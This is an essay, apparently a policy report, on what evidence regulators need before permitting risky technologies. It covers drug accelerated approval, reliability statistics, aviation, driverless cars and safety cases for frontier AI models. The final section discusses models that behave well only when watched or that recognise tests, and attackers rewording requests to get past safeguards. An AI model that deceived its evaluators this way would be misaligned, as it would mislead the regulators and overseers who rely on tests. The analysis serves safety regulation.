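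The usual surrogate for cancer drugs is the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount. It is quick to measure, but a patient whose tumour shrinks may not live longer, because the tumour can grow back or the drug's side effects can cancel the gain.

The European Union's version is the conditional marketing authorisation. *A Statistical Concept for Conditional Marketing Authorisation* lists its four requirements:

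1. The medicine's benefits outweigh its risks on the evidence so far.
2. The company will probably be able to supply comprehensive data later.
3. The medicine meets an unmet medical need.
4. The benefit of having it now exceeds the risk of not yet having all the data.

The authorisation comes with "specific obligations", usually further trials with due dates. It must be renewed every year, as *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* explains. On paper this is stricter than the American arrangement, because the permission expires unless it is renewed.

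### How often the proof arrived

Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, traced all 166 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, 102 of them (61 per cent) had regular approval, 30 (18 per cent) had been withdrawn and 34 (20 per cent) were still unresolved. The median time was 3.1 years to regular approval and 3.8 years to withdrawal. These medians leave out the unresolved uses, so they make the programme look somewhat faster than it is.

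Among the drugs in the study that eventually won regular approval, those whose confirmatory trial was already under way at the time of accelerated approval took a median of 2.8 years to get it, compared with 5.6 years for the rest. At those medians, a drug with 4,000 new patients a year would be given to roughly 11,000 people before regular approval instead of 22,000.

Starting early may not explain the whole gap, since companies might start trials sooner for the drugs they believe in, but there are good reasons to think it helps. Once a drug is on sale, patients have less reason to join a trial that might assign them the older treatment, and a company that doubts its drug has less reason to hurry. A drug sold to 5,000 patients a year at $100,000 each would bring in $500 million for every year of delay. Tibau and colleagues found that confirmatory trials finished soonest for the drugs with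 the most convincing benefits, and concluded that doctors and patients should treat a late trial as a warning.

In December 2022, Congress addressed the timing problem by giving the FDA authority to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, or within a specified time afterwards. The same law required more frequent progress reports and set out a quicker procedure for withdrawing approval. The drugs in the study all received accelerated approval by the end of 2022, so their record does not show whether the reform has worked.

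A drug can receive regular approval without having been shown to prolong life. Patients lived longer in only 34 of the 102 confirmatory trials, and quality of life improved in 14 of the 35 that reported on it. Ian Liu and colleagues examined 46 cancer uses approved between 2013 and 2017, each with more than five years of follow-up. According to the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2024), 63 per cent had converted to regular approval but only 43 per cent had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials. At least nine therefore converted without showing one. This is partly because a confirmatory trial may itself use a surrogate, so it can finish on time without establishing whether the drug benefits patients.

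According to AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*, the time to withdraw a drug without clinical benefit fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 over the period Liu's team studied, while the time to regular approval rose from 1.6 years to 3.6. Trials were still running for 15 per cent of the 46 uses after a median of 6.3 years.

Europe has been slower to reach final outcomes, even though its conditional authorisations expire annually. Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)*, followed the 26 cancer medicines that received conditional authorisation in those years. Of the 28 main studies supporting the authorisations, 26 had no comparison group, and the median study measured the drug's effect in about 100 patients. By March 2025, ten medicines had converted to standard authorisation, two had left the market and 14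 were still conditional. The estimated median time to a final outcome was 4.5 years.

Four of those 14 had passed the last due date for their evidence. One of them, the breast cancer drug trastuzumab deruxtecan, had passed it by more than three years, but European guidelines now recommend the drug with the highest grade, so a missed date does not prove that a drug is bad. Missed dates do suggest that the yearly renewal works more as a review than as a deadline. Public insurers did not wait for the outcome either. Spain agreed to pay for 22 of the 26, after a median of 2.4 years.

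### One drug from approval to withdrawal

Belantamab mafodotin, which GSK sold as Blenrep, treats multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The European Commission authorised it conditionally on 25 August 2020 for patients whose disease had progressed after four earlier treatments. The supporting trial compared two doses of the drug and had no control group on another treatment. About a third of patients responded at either dose, with a rate of 33 per cent at the lower dose (confidence interval 23 to 45 per cent). GSK took on two obligations to supply more evidence, the last due in July 2024.

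In November 2022 GSK announced that its confirmatory trial had failed. Patients on the drug had not gone significantly longer without their disease worsening than patients on an established combination. GSK began withdrawing the drug from the American market that month, at the FDA's request. European regulators eventually recommended against renewing the authorisation, which ended on 14 December 2023, about 13 months after the trial result and 3.3 years after the first approval.

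The system worked in the sense that the evidence arrived before its due date and the permission ended. But patients had taken the drug, which often damaged the surface of the eye, for more than two years before anyone knew how it compared with the alternative. Despite the earlier failure, the European Commission authorised the drug again in 2025, in combination with other medicines, after new randomised trials.

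Counting medicines can also hide failures. Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues list rucaparib, an ovarian cancer drug, among the ten that converted. Its confirmatory trial had failed to show that patients lived longer on it than on chemotherapy, and in 2022 the European Medicines Agency recommended ending its original authorised use. The drug stayed on the market for a different use.

### When "prove later" is more than a promise

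The case for early permission is strongest when people would die waiting. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimates how accelerated approval affected patients in Medicare, the American public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. The study combined insurance claims with trial results in a survival model, covering 90 uses of cancer drugs approved from 2012 to 2020. It estimates that about 179,000 people got early access and gained a total of about 76,000 years of life. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained.

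Three approvals, two for lung cancer and one for melanoma, accounted for 68 per cent of those years. About 30,000 people took drugs for uses that were later withdrawn, and fewer than half of all the patients took a drug for a use with a proven survival benefit. If the regulator had refused every early application, those 30,000 people would have been spared the drugs, but the 76,000 years would have been lost. To improve on both that policy and the actual approvals, it would have had to know in advance which three drugs mattered most. To, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway*, with better outcomes than existing treatments for most of the drugs they studied. Most of these researchers work for Genentech, a drug company, and comparisons outside randomised trials can make a drug look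 better because the patients who took it were healthier.

Whether an early permission is a reasonable bet depends on four things.

The regulator should be able to limit how much harm a mistake can do. When a reactor is restricted to 5 per cent power, physics sets that limit. Accelerated approval restricts a drug to a particular disease but usually doesn't limit the number of patients, so more people are exposed as sales grow.

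The missing evidence should be on its way and should answer the open question. A trial that has already enrolled patients meets this condition far better than a promise to start one. The tests at Shoreham did not meet it at all.

A regulator that grants permission early must be able and willing to end it. It matters a lot whether the holder or the regulator has to act. A permission with an expiry date lapses unless the holder earns a renewal, while an open-ended one continues until the regulator makes a case for withdrawing it. But the European record suggests that if a regulator renews year after year, an expiring permission can become something like an open-ended one.

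Withdrawing the permission should also end most of the harm. A patient can stop taking a tablet, though they cannot recover the months spent on it. Gene therapy is harder to reverse, because doctors often give it once and cannot remove it. *Addressing Efficacy Uncertainties in Expedited Programs for Gene Therapy Products* describes European obligations for haemophilia treatments that mainly extend the follow-up of patients who have already had them. That evidence may protect future patients but does little for those already treated. The same difficulty limits the staged release of an AI model once outsiders have their own copies.

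Reversibility, limited stakes and forthcoming evidence can make up for one another. Irradiating a reactor is irreversible, but little is at stake at low power. A drug that thousands of people take can still be reasonable to permit if a large trial will report within the year. Forthcoming evidence is the hardest to do without, because if none is coming, the regulator will know no more at the renewal date than it did at the start, and more people will depend on renewal. A regulator can guard against that by stating in the permission which study it is waiting for, when the results are due, and what result would end the permission.

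## Can safety be demonstrated before use, and how sure must a regulator be?

Tests before a machine enters service can show that it rarely fails, but they usually can't show that it almost never fails, which is what people expect of reactors and airliners. This limit is statistical, and it remains even when the machine passes every test.

### The rule of three

Suppose the operator of the invented plant finally runs its backup pump at full flow, and the pump starts properly 30 times out of 30. A pump that failed one start in ten would have only about a 4 per cent chance of passing all 30 (0.9 to the power of 30). The operator can therefore claim, with slightly more than 95 per cent confidence, that the pump fails less than one start in ten. It can't claim a failure rate below one in a hundred, because a pump that failed that often would still have about a 74 per cent chance of passing all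 30.

In general, if a machine fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. Showing a rate below one in a billion per hour takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years.

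One failure during testing raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so supporting the claim of 1 in 10,000 would take about 47,000 trials. Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra trials than showing a lower failure rate. If there are no failures, moving from 95 to 99.9 per cent confidence takes only 2.3 times as many trials, and it makes the tester fifty times less likely to pass a machine whose failure rate is at the limit. Showing a failure rate fifty times lower takes fifty times as many trials.

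The rule holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the pump's weakness is cold weather, the operator learns almost nothing about how it will start in January from thirty starts on one mild afternoon. Engineers have to judge whether the trials are representative, and the calculation gives the same result even if they judge wrongly.

### Software and the billion-hour target

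Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar limit by a different argument. They considered an observer who has no prior opinion of a program and watches it run for t hours without failing. On their analysis, the observer should put the chance of another s hours without failure at t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 and only a 1 in 11 chance of running another 10,000. The observer would have to watch a billion hours without failure before giving even odds on a billion more.

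An observer who already trusts the program can test for less time, but that trust needs a basis. In one example, a tester who wants a median life of a million hours but will test for only a thousand essentially has to believe in the million hours before starting. A good record on earlier projects helps less than one might hope. If a team's methods have met the target on all n earlier projects, and nothing else is known, the chance that they will meet it on the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes out of eight, the next program still has a one in ten chance of falling short.

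Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns. In test data from a command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the remaining faults rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

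Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, came to the same conclusion that year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A tester running a single copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the average wait would be 114 years.

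Engineers usually deal with an unreliable part by installing several. Three teams could each write the same program, and the aircraft could follow any answer that at least two programs gave. If each program made one error in a million runs, and the errors were independent, two would fail on the same run only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than independence would predict. Testers also can't easily measure how often shared errors occur. If they occur once in 10 million hours, a tester could watch for 100 years and probably see none.

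Some systems can be tested enough before use. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program handling one input a day could be shown to meet the target after about 1.3 years of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. They had little interest in such slow systems because flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second. A regulator might be more interested, because some safety equipment acts only in an emergency and engineers can simulate thousands of emergencies.

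Cheap computing has since made that kind of simulation much easier. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledged this but pointed out that after a billion simulated hours, the weakest part of the evidence may be the simulator, or the software that marks each answer right or wrong.

### Driverless cars

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same calculation to driverless cars. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

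That is the best case. If the cars were actually 20 per cent safer than human drivers, the same fleet would have to drive about 5 billion miles, which would take 225 years, to establish the difference, and even then the trial would have only an even chance of succeeding. Injuries are far easier to study because they are common. Human drivers cause about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 4 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the cars match that rate.

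Ten years later, at the end of March 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver. It reports 94 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had on comparable roads, which works out at about 3 such crashes instead of 50. That is strong evidence, even allowing for the company's interest in the result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety made its own count over about 50 million driverless miles and also found a lower crash rate (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*).

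Waymo still does not report fatal crashes separately, because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. Even if there had been no deaths over that distance, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound on the death rate at about 1.4 per 100 million miles, which is higher than the rate Kalra and Paddock used for human drivers.

The record also covers only particular conditions. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo leaves motorways out of its comparison, and its cities see little snow. The record also combines results from many versions of the software, so it is only indirect evidence about next month's version. To address this, Waymo judges each new version before release with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It then checks that judgement against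 crash data. Waymo could collect those 220 million miles of evidence only because regulators allowed its cars onto the streets before that evidence existed.

### How aviation certifies what it cannot test

American guidance on airliners asks that any system failure likely to destroy the aircraft happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived that figure from accident records. Airliners had been having roughly one serious accident per million hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators allowed for about a hundred ways in which the systems might cause a disaster, so each could happen no more than once in a billion hours. According to Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, if a single critical system only just met this target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in that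 system over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

Since nobody can test for 3 billion hours, engineers test the parts and calculate the rest. Suppose an aircraft becomes uncontrollable only if two hydraulic systems fail in the same hour. About 300,000 hours on a test rig without a failure could show that each system fails less than once in 100,000 hours. Multiplying the two rates gives one double failure in 10 billion hours, which is well within the target.

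Multiplying the two failure probabilities is valid only if nothing can disable both systems at once. In 1989 an engine of a DC-10 broke apart over Iowa, and the fragments cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems. Much of design analysis is therefore a search for shared causes of failure, and if the search misses one, the calculated probability will be too low.

Certifiers stopped asking for a numerical failure rate for software. The one-in-a-billion target excluded software faults, and the avionics software standard that Littlewood and Strigini discussed set no figure because the available estimation methods were not trustworthy. It relied on good practice and documentation instead. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes an avionics standard that omits guidance on predicting reliability from development data for much the same reason. Littlewood and Strigini complained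 that certifiers were demanding a very low failure rate and then, since nobody could prove it, accepting a method that fell short. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, which depends on its flight software, even though, according to *Design for validation*, the authority's head of avionics conceded that it could not fully verify that software.

The best argument for this system is that airliners seldom crash. But that evidence came from flying them, and it supports a new design only as far as the design resembles earlier ones. Boeing's analysis of the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would quickly counter a mistaken nose-down command from new software. In 2018 and 2019 two crews could not, and 346 people died. By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini were also disappointed that the industry had collected so little evidence on how well its recommended practices worked.

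Under draft guidance from British nuclear regulators in 1991, a plant's designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. If the plant needed better protection, they had to add a separate safety system. By the rule of three, about 30,000 realistic simulated emergencies without a failure would support a claim of 1 in 10,000, and engineers can run that many. Where designers can divide the protection this way, demonstrated safety becomes a practical standard for each part, although someone still has to argue that the parts won't fail together.

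### The British duty and the Nimrod safety case

Britain's general safety law, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable", without specifying an acceptable failure rate. Regulators describe the duty as reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal had already held that an employer must compare a risk with the money, time and trouble of removing it, and may leave the risk in place only if these are grossly disproportionate to it.

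Suppose a new valve would prevent an expected 0.02 deaths over a plant's life. If society will pay £2 million to prevent one death, the valve is worth £40,000. At a price of £60,000 it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the British duty would almost certainly require it, because £60,000 is not grossly more than £40,000. At £1 million the operator could refuse. At £200,000 it is debatable whether the operator must install the valve, and the answer depends partly on how dangerous the plant already is.

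In a prosecution, the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. The burden of proof is therefore much as it would be under demonstrated safety, but an operator can't simply stop reducing risk once it falls below a stated level. As rough limits, British regulators ordinarily won't tolerate a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 a year, whatever it costs to reduce it, and they seldom press for improvements once the risk is below about 1 in a million a year.

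Operators of hazardous British installations usually make this argument in a safety case. The method lets them combine tests, calculations and operating experience, which helps when no single test is conclusive. It also lets an author start with the conclusion and collect whatever supports it.

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in flight and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who investigated for the government, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably escaped and ignited on a very hot air pipe. The safety case that BAE Systems had finished for the fleet the year before should have caught the danger. But the people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for some thirty years, and they had treated the work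 as a paperwork exercise. About 40 per cent of the hazards were still open and another 30 per cent were unclassified. Haddon-Cave judged the document virtually worthless as a safety tool.

Thirty years of flying is some evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than it seems. If a fleet had flown 400,000 hours (an invented figure) without such a fire, we could be 95 per cent confident only that the rate was below about one fire in 130,000 hours. Some of the thirty years' flying was also not relevant, because the RAF added in-flight refuelling only in 1982.

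The deeper fault was that the safety case would have reached the same conclusion whether or not the aircraft was dangerous. An argument like that should not change a regulator's confidence, however long it is. Haddon-Cave suggested calling such documents "risk cases" to remind the people writing them to look for danger. A new name may not change much by itself. It probably helps more to pay someone independent to look for flaws, and to record which flaws they looked for and how likely they were to find them.

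### How small a probability is small enough

A regulator who can't be certain has to decide how much doubt to accept. Suppose a system will bring a benefit B if it is safe and cause a loss L if it is dangerous, and the probability that it is dangerous is p. Approval then has an expected value of (1 − p)B − pL, and refusal has a value of zero. Approval is the better choice when

p < B/(B + L)

If approving a safe system gains 1 and approving a dangerous one loses 99, the threshold for refusal is a 1 per cent chance of danger. If experience with similar systems suggests that 2 per cent are dangerous, the regulator should refuse. Approving 1,000 such applications would gain 980 from the safe systems and lose 1,980 from the 20 dangerous ones.

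Now suppose a test catches 80 per cent of dangerous systems and wrongly fails 10 per cent of safe ones. Then 4 of the 20 dangerous systems pass, along with 882 of the 980 safe ones. A system that passes therefore has a 4 in 886 chance of being dangerous, or about 0.45 per cent, and the regulator should approve it. Over the 1,000 applications, approving only the systems that pass gains 882 and loses 396. Even this imperfect test justifies approving systems that the regulator would otherwise refuse.

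A weaker test might not change the decision. If it caught only half the dangerous systems, 10 would pass along with the 882 safe ones. A system that passed would then have a 1.1 per cent chance of being dangerous, and the regulator should still refuse it. The test has to catch about 56 per cent of dangerous systems to change the decision, and a larger loss raises that requirement quickly. In the table, the benefit is fixed at 1, the starting probability of danger at 2 per cent and the rate of false alarms at 10 per cent.

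| Loss if the system is dangerous | Highest acceptable probability of danger | Share of dangerous systems the test must catch |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | None: the regulator can approve without the test |
| 99 | 1% | 56% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 96% |
| 9,999 | 0.01% | 99.6% |

The requirement in the last row is harder to meet than it looks, because the test may have an unnoticed flaw. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the test cannot detect the danger, repeating it can't raise the share of dangerous cases it catches much above 99 per cent. That would be enough for a loss of 999 but not for a loss of 9,999. For the larger loss, the regulator would need a different kind of evidence or a way to reduce the loss. The same limit applies to evaluations of AI models.

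These sums also show why "95 per cent confidence" is easy to misread. Suppose a dangerous machine fails on average once in 10,000 uses and a safe one never fails. A dangerous machine then has a 5 per cent chance of surviving 30,000 trials. If 2 per cent of the machines tested are dangerous, one that survives has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being dangerous. If half are dangerous, the chance is nearly 5 per cent. A regulator who accepts at most a 1 per cent chance of danger would approve the machine in the first case and refuse it in the second, on the same test result.

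Nobody knows the starting probability, so the formula may make a guess look scientific, but the regulator often doesn't need an exact figure. With the 80 per cent test and a threshold of 1 per cent, a pass justifies approval whenever the starting probability is below about 4.3 per cent. Experts who put it at 1 and 3 per cent would therefore reach the same decision after a pass. Experts need to resolve their disagreement only when their estimates fall on either side of that figure, as 2 and 10 per cent do.

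### When the regulator can wait

The formula compares approval with permanent refusal, but a regulator can often postpone the decision. The system that passed the test has a 0.45 per cent chance of being dangerous. Suppose a further study will show within a year whether it is, and that waiting would lose a tenth of the benefit.

If release is irreversible, the expected value of approving now is about 0.55 and that of waiting is about 0.90, because a regulator that waits keeps nine-tenths of the benefit of a safe system and avoids the whole loss from a dangerous one. The regulator should therefore wait, even though the probability of danger is well under 1 per cent. Compared with waiting, approving now gains only 0.1 if the system is safe and loses 99 if it is dangerous, so the probability of danger above which the regulator should wait falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 99), or about 0.1 per cent.

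If the regulator can recall the system after a year, and a dangerous one would do only 10 units of harm by then, immediate approval is worth about 0.95 and the regulator should not wait. Being able to recall a system can therefore justify approving it on weaker evidence. The argument for waiting also depends on the study being completed, because waiting for evidence that nobody is collecting amounts to refusing approval.

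### Precaution and the cost of refusal

At the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, governments declared that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Under stronger versions of this precautionary principle, regulators would refuse permission until the developer has shown there is no serious danger.

Part of the case for precaution follows from the formula, because the acceptable probability shrinks towards zero as the loss grows. Doubt about the estimate also counts against approval. Suppose analysts put the chance of danger at 0.1 per cent, but there is one chance in ten that their analysis is wrong and the true figure is 5 per cent. The regulator should then use a probability of about 0.6 per cent. For a loss of 999, this changes a borderline approval into a clear refusal.

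The formula leaves out part of the case. Relying on an average makes sense for someone who makes many similar bets and can survive losing a few, but no later gains can make up for a loss from which nobody recovers. People who would bear the harm without sharing in the benefit also have a valid complaint, even if the total benefit outweighs the total harm.

The strongest version still fails, because people can also die when a regulator refuses a technology. In 2016 Mark Rosekind, then head of the American road safety regulator, pointed out that 35,200 people had died on the country's roads the year before, and asked how many more would die while regulators waited for perfect cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes modelling by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, who found that releasing driverless cars once they were just better than human drivers, rather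 than nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. Requiring proof that the cars are harmless would protect people from the new danger but leave them exposed to the larger one from human drivers.

Suppose driverless cars take over a tenth of all driving. If they are 20 per cent safer than human drivers, they save about 700 lives a year, and if they are 20 per cent more dangerous, they cause about 700 more deaths. Because the benefit and the loss are equal, the regulator should approve the cars if the chance that they are more dangerous is below 50 per cent. It could also recall a bad fleet. However, RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warns that the public might turn against the whole technology after a few early crashes. If a bad fleet also caused a delay that led to another 6,300 deaths, the loss would be 7,000 lives and the threshold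 would fall to about 9 per cent.

Regulators may not weigh wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals evenly. Officials have an incentive to refuse because the victims of a bad approval can be identified and can sue, while the people whom a refused product would have saved usually never find out. A company with billions at stake pushes the other way, and it can lobby for years. Either kind of pressure would be easier to see if regulators wrote down the benefit, the loss and the resulting threshold before the test results arrived.

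The required confidence should therefore rise with the stakes. A car that is easy to recall and replaces a deadly alternative might need little more than even odds of being safer. A system whose potential loss is 99 times its benefit needs 99 per cent confidence, and one whose potential loss is 999 times its benefit needs 99.9 per cent. A 95 per cent threshold is right only when the loss is 19 times the benefit. The NRC therefore had good reason at Oyster Creek not to equate reasonable assurance with that figure, though it did not specify another.

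Statistics can't determine how large a loss society should be willing to risk. Littlewood and Strigini argue that when the evidence can't show that a system meets the required level of safety, officials can keep it out of use, deploy it with limited confidence in its safety, or set a lower requirement. They think officials who lower the requirement should defend that choice as a political decision about acceptable risk rather than overstate the technical evidence.

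## What would count as reasonable assurance for a frontier AI model?

A developer seeking a licence for a frontier AI model would have to argue from several kinds of incomplete evidence that the model is safe. It could not run the model for long enough to prove this, just as engineers cannot test an airliner for 3 billion hours. Researchers most often propose that the developer submit a safety case, the document that regulators of nuclear plants, petrochemical sites and railways approve before they grant a licence.

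*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gave an early account of what a safety case would contain. The scope identifies the model, its safeguards, who may use it and how long the argument holds. The objective defines "safe enough". The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims, each supported by evidence. Reviewers assume that the model is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

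Buhl and colleagues suggested, as a sample objective, that a model should have less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 30 million years of use without such an event to show this from experience. Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to aim for easier objectives, such as showing that a model stays below a set level of some dangerous capability. The developer must then explain why a model below that level is safe enough.

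Buhl and colleagues list four arguments a developer could make: the model is unable to cause serious harm, outside controls would stop it, it could cause harm but reliably doesn't, or other AI systems have checked it. In 2024 they thought that only inability arguments had reasonably well-established methods, and that those arguments would stop working as models improved. Developers would then need the other arguments at a time when the stakes were higher.

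Instead of requiring safety cases, a regulator could write specific rules. These are easier for outsiders to check, but they go out of date, and experts may not know which practices make a model safe. Buhl and colleagues concluded that safety cases suited a fast-moving industry with a few rich developers, and that rules could replace them as each level of capability became familiar. They conceded that there was little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

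### A safety case for one claim

Suppose a developer wants to offer a model to the public and claims that it does not materially help a novice make a biological weapon. A short safety case might look like this.

| Part | What the developer submits | Where it rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | This version of the model, with its safeguards on, available only through the company's servers for one year | How much better users will get at drawing out its abilities during the year |
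| Objective | Novices complete a harmless stand-in task at most 5 percentage points more often with the model than with search engines and textbooks | Who counts as a novice, why the limit is 5 points, and how closely the task resembles the real one |
| Inability argument | A trial of the model without its safeguards, and tests by biologists | Whether volunteers try as hard as a real attacker would |
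| Control argument | Attempts by hired testers to get past the safeguards, and records of how well monitoring works | Whether future attackers will be better than the testers |
| Conclusion | The claim holds if either argument holds | Whether one mistake could defeat both |
| Remaining risk | A statement of what could still go wrong, signed by a named executive | Whether the benefits justify accepting it |

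Anthropic's early scheme of AI Safety Levels is a precedent for comparing the model with search engines and textbooks. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) reports that, under this scheme, a model could give some instructions for biological weapons and still belong to a lower level if the instructions were not significantly better than those available from such sources.

Suppose that 10 of 100 volunteers in the trial complete the task with ordinary sources, and 12 of another 100 complete it with the model. The difference is 2 percentage points, below the limit of 5. But the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −7 to +11 points, so the model might have doubled the success rate. If the success rates stayed the same, the developer would need about 840 volunteers in each group to bring the upper end of the interval below 5 points. After the small trial, the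 developer could truthfully report "no significant difference", but that would not show that the difference was small.

Even the larger trial measures only success at the stand-in task. Biologists would have to judge what that success implies about a real weapon, which no one can safely test.

For the control argument, the developer needs evidence about persistent attackers as well as single requests. If the safeguards refuse 95 per cent of harmful requests and attempts are independent, someone who rewords a request 50 times has about a 92 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. If monitoring also gives each attempt a one in five chance of getting the account closed, the chance of getting an answer first falls to about 20 per cent, at least until the person opens another account.

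Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that the inability argument is wrong and a 10 per cent chance that the control argument is. If the two are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1.5 per cent. But a single unknown prompting technique could both reveal abilities that the trial missed and get past the safeguards, just as a single engine failure could disable all three of the DC-10's hydraulic systems. If the arguments share weaknesses like that, the chance that both are wrong could be as high as 10 per cent.

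A regulator could fairly find reasonable assurance in a case like this if it had said beforehand what would lead it to refuse a license. For example, it might refuse if the trial's upper bound exceeded 5 points, or if any hired tester got a usable answer within 200 hours. Experts could dispute those thresholds, much as the objectors at Oyster Creek disputed the required thickness of the steel, and outsiders could check whether the developer had met them. Under a numerical standard of demonstrated safety, the developer would also have to convert its results into a probability of catastrophe, and it has no good way to do that with results from a stand-in task.

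### Why the evidence is weaker than for a reactor

Reactor engineers also rely on judgement, but they start with operating records for pumps and steel, and with physical limits on what a core can release. For general-purpose AI, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) found that methods for assessing risk were too new to support good quantitative analysis. Experience with one model also provides only indirect evidence about its successor, which may have abilities the earlier model lacked.

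Tests can miss dangerous abilities or ways around the safeguards. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. Better prompts and supporting software can also improve a model after testing. The sample case by Buhl and colleagues therefore allows for a year of such improvements, and the developer must prepare a new case once the model improves by more than that.

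A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes two models that give identical answers in testing, although one has learned to follow its developer's instructions and the other to follow them only when someone is watching. The paper cites evidence that AI systems in 2024 could already sometimes recognise when they were being tested.

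A licensing decision could be reversed if dangerous systems recognise the test and behave well during it. In the earlier example, the test caught 80 per cent of dangerous systems, above the 56 per cent needed, so the regulator could approve a system that passed. If half of the dangerous systems recognised the test and behaved well, it would catch only 40 per cent, and the regulator should refuse.

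Misuse creates a further difficulty that corrosion in a reactor does not, because people deliberately look for requests that a model's safeguards miss. If a model answered a million randomly chosen requests without giving a dangerous answer, the developer could conclude that the failure rate for similar requests was below about 3 in a million. But an attacker needs to find only one of the rare requests that work, and can then share it with others.

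### Asking for proof

Wasil and colleagues would respond to this uncertainty by putting the burden of proof on the developer. Under "affirmative safety", their version of demonstrated safety, regulators would set a maximum probability for each kind of catastrophe, and developers would have to show that the risk from their activities stayed below it. Their illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for a major biological threat and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power.

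There is a good argument that the developer should lose if the evidence is unclear, because it creates the risk, profits from the model and knows most about it. But the limits are less precise than they look, because Wasil and colleagues apply them to each developer and do not specify a period. If the limit of 1 in 100,000 applied each year, ten developers that just met it could together create a risk of about 1 in 1,000 over a decade. The nuclear precedent they cite is also looser than they suggest, because the NRC's safety goals are not a licensing test for individual plants.

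Wasil and colleagues would let developers use evidence about a model's outputs, internal workings and training, as well as about the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans. They suggest checking tools for examining internal workings by giving testers 100 models that behave identically, an unknown number of them deceptive, and asking the testers to find the deceptive ones. In 2024 they acknowledged that research on internal workings had not yet produced findings that would meaningfully strengthen a case for safety. A regulator that applied their limits strictly at the time could probably have approved only models that were safe because they were too weak to do harm.

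Dalrymple and colleagues want a mathematical guarantee of safety, an approach they call "guaranteed safe AI." It has three components: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee could be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure. They argue that tests alone cannot provide enough confidence for the most capable systems.

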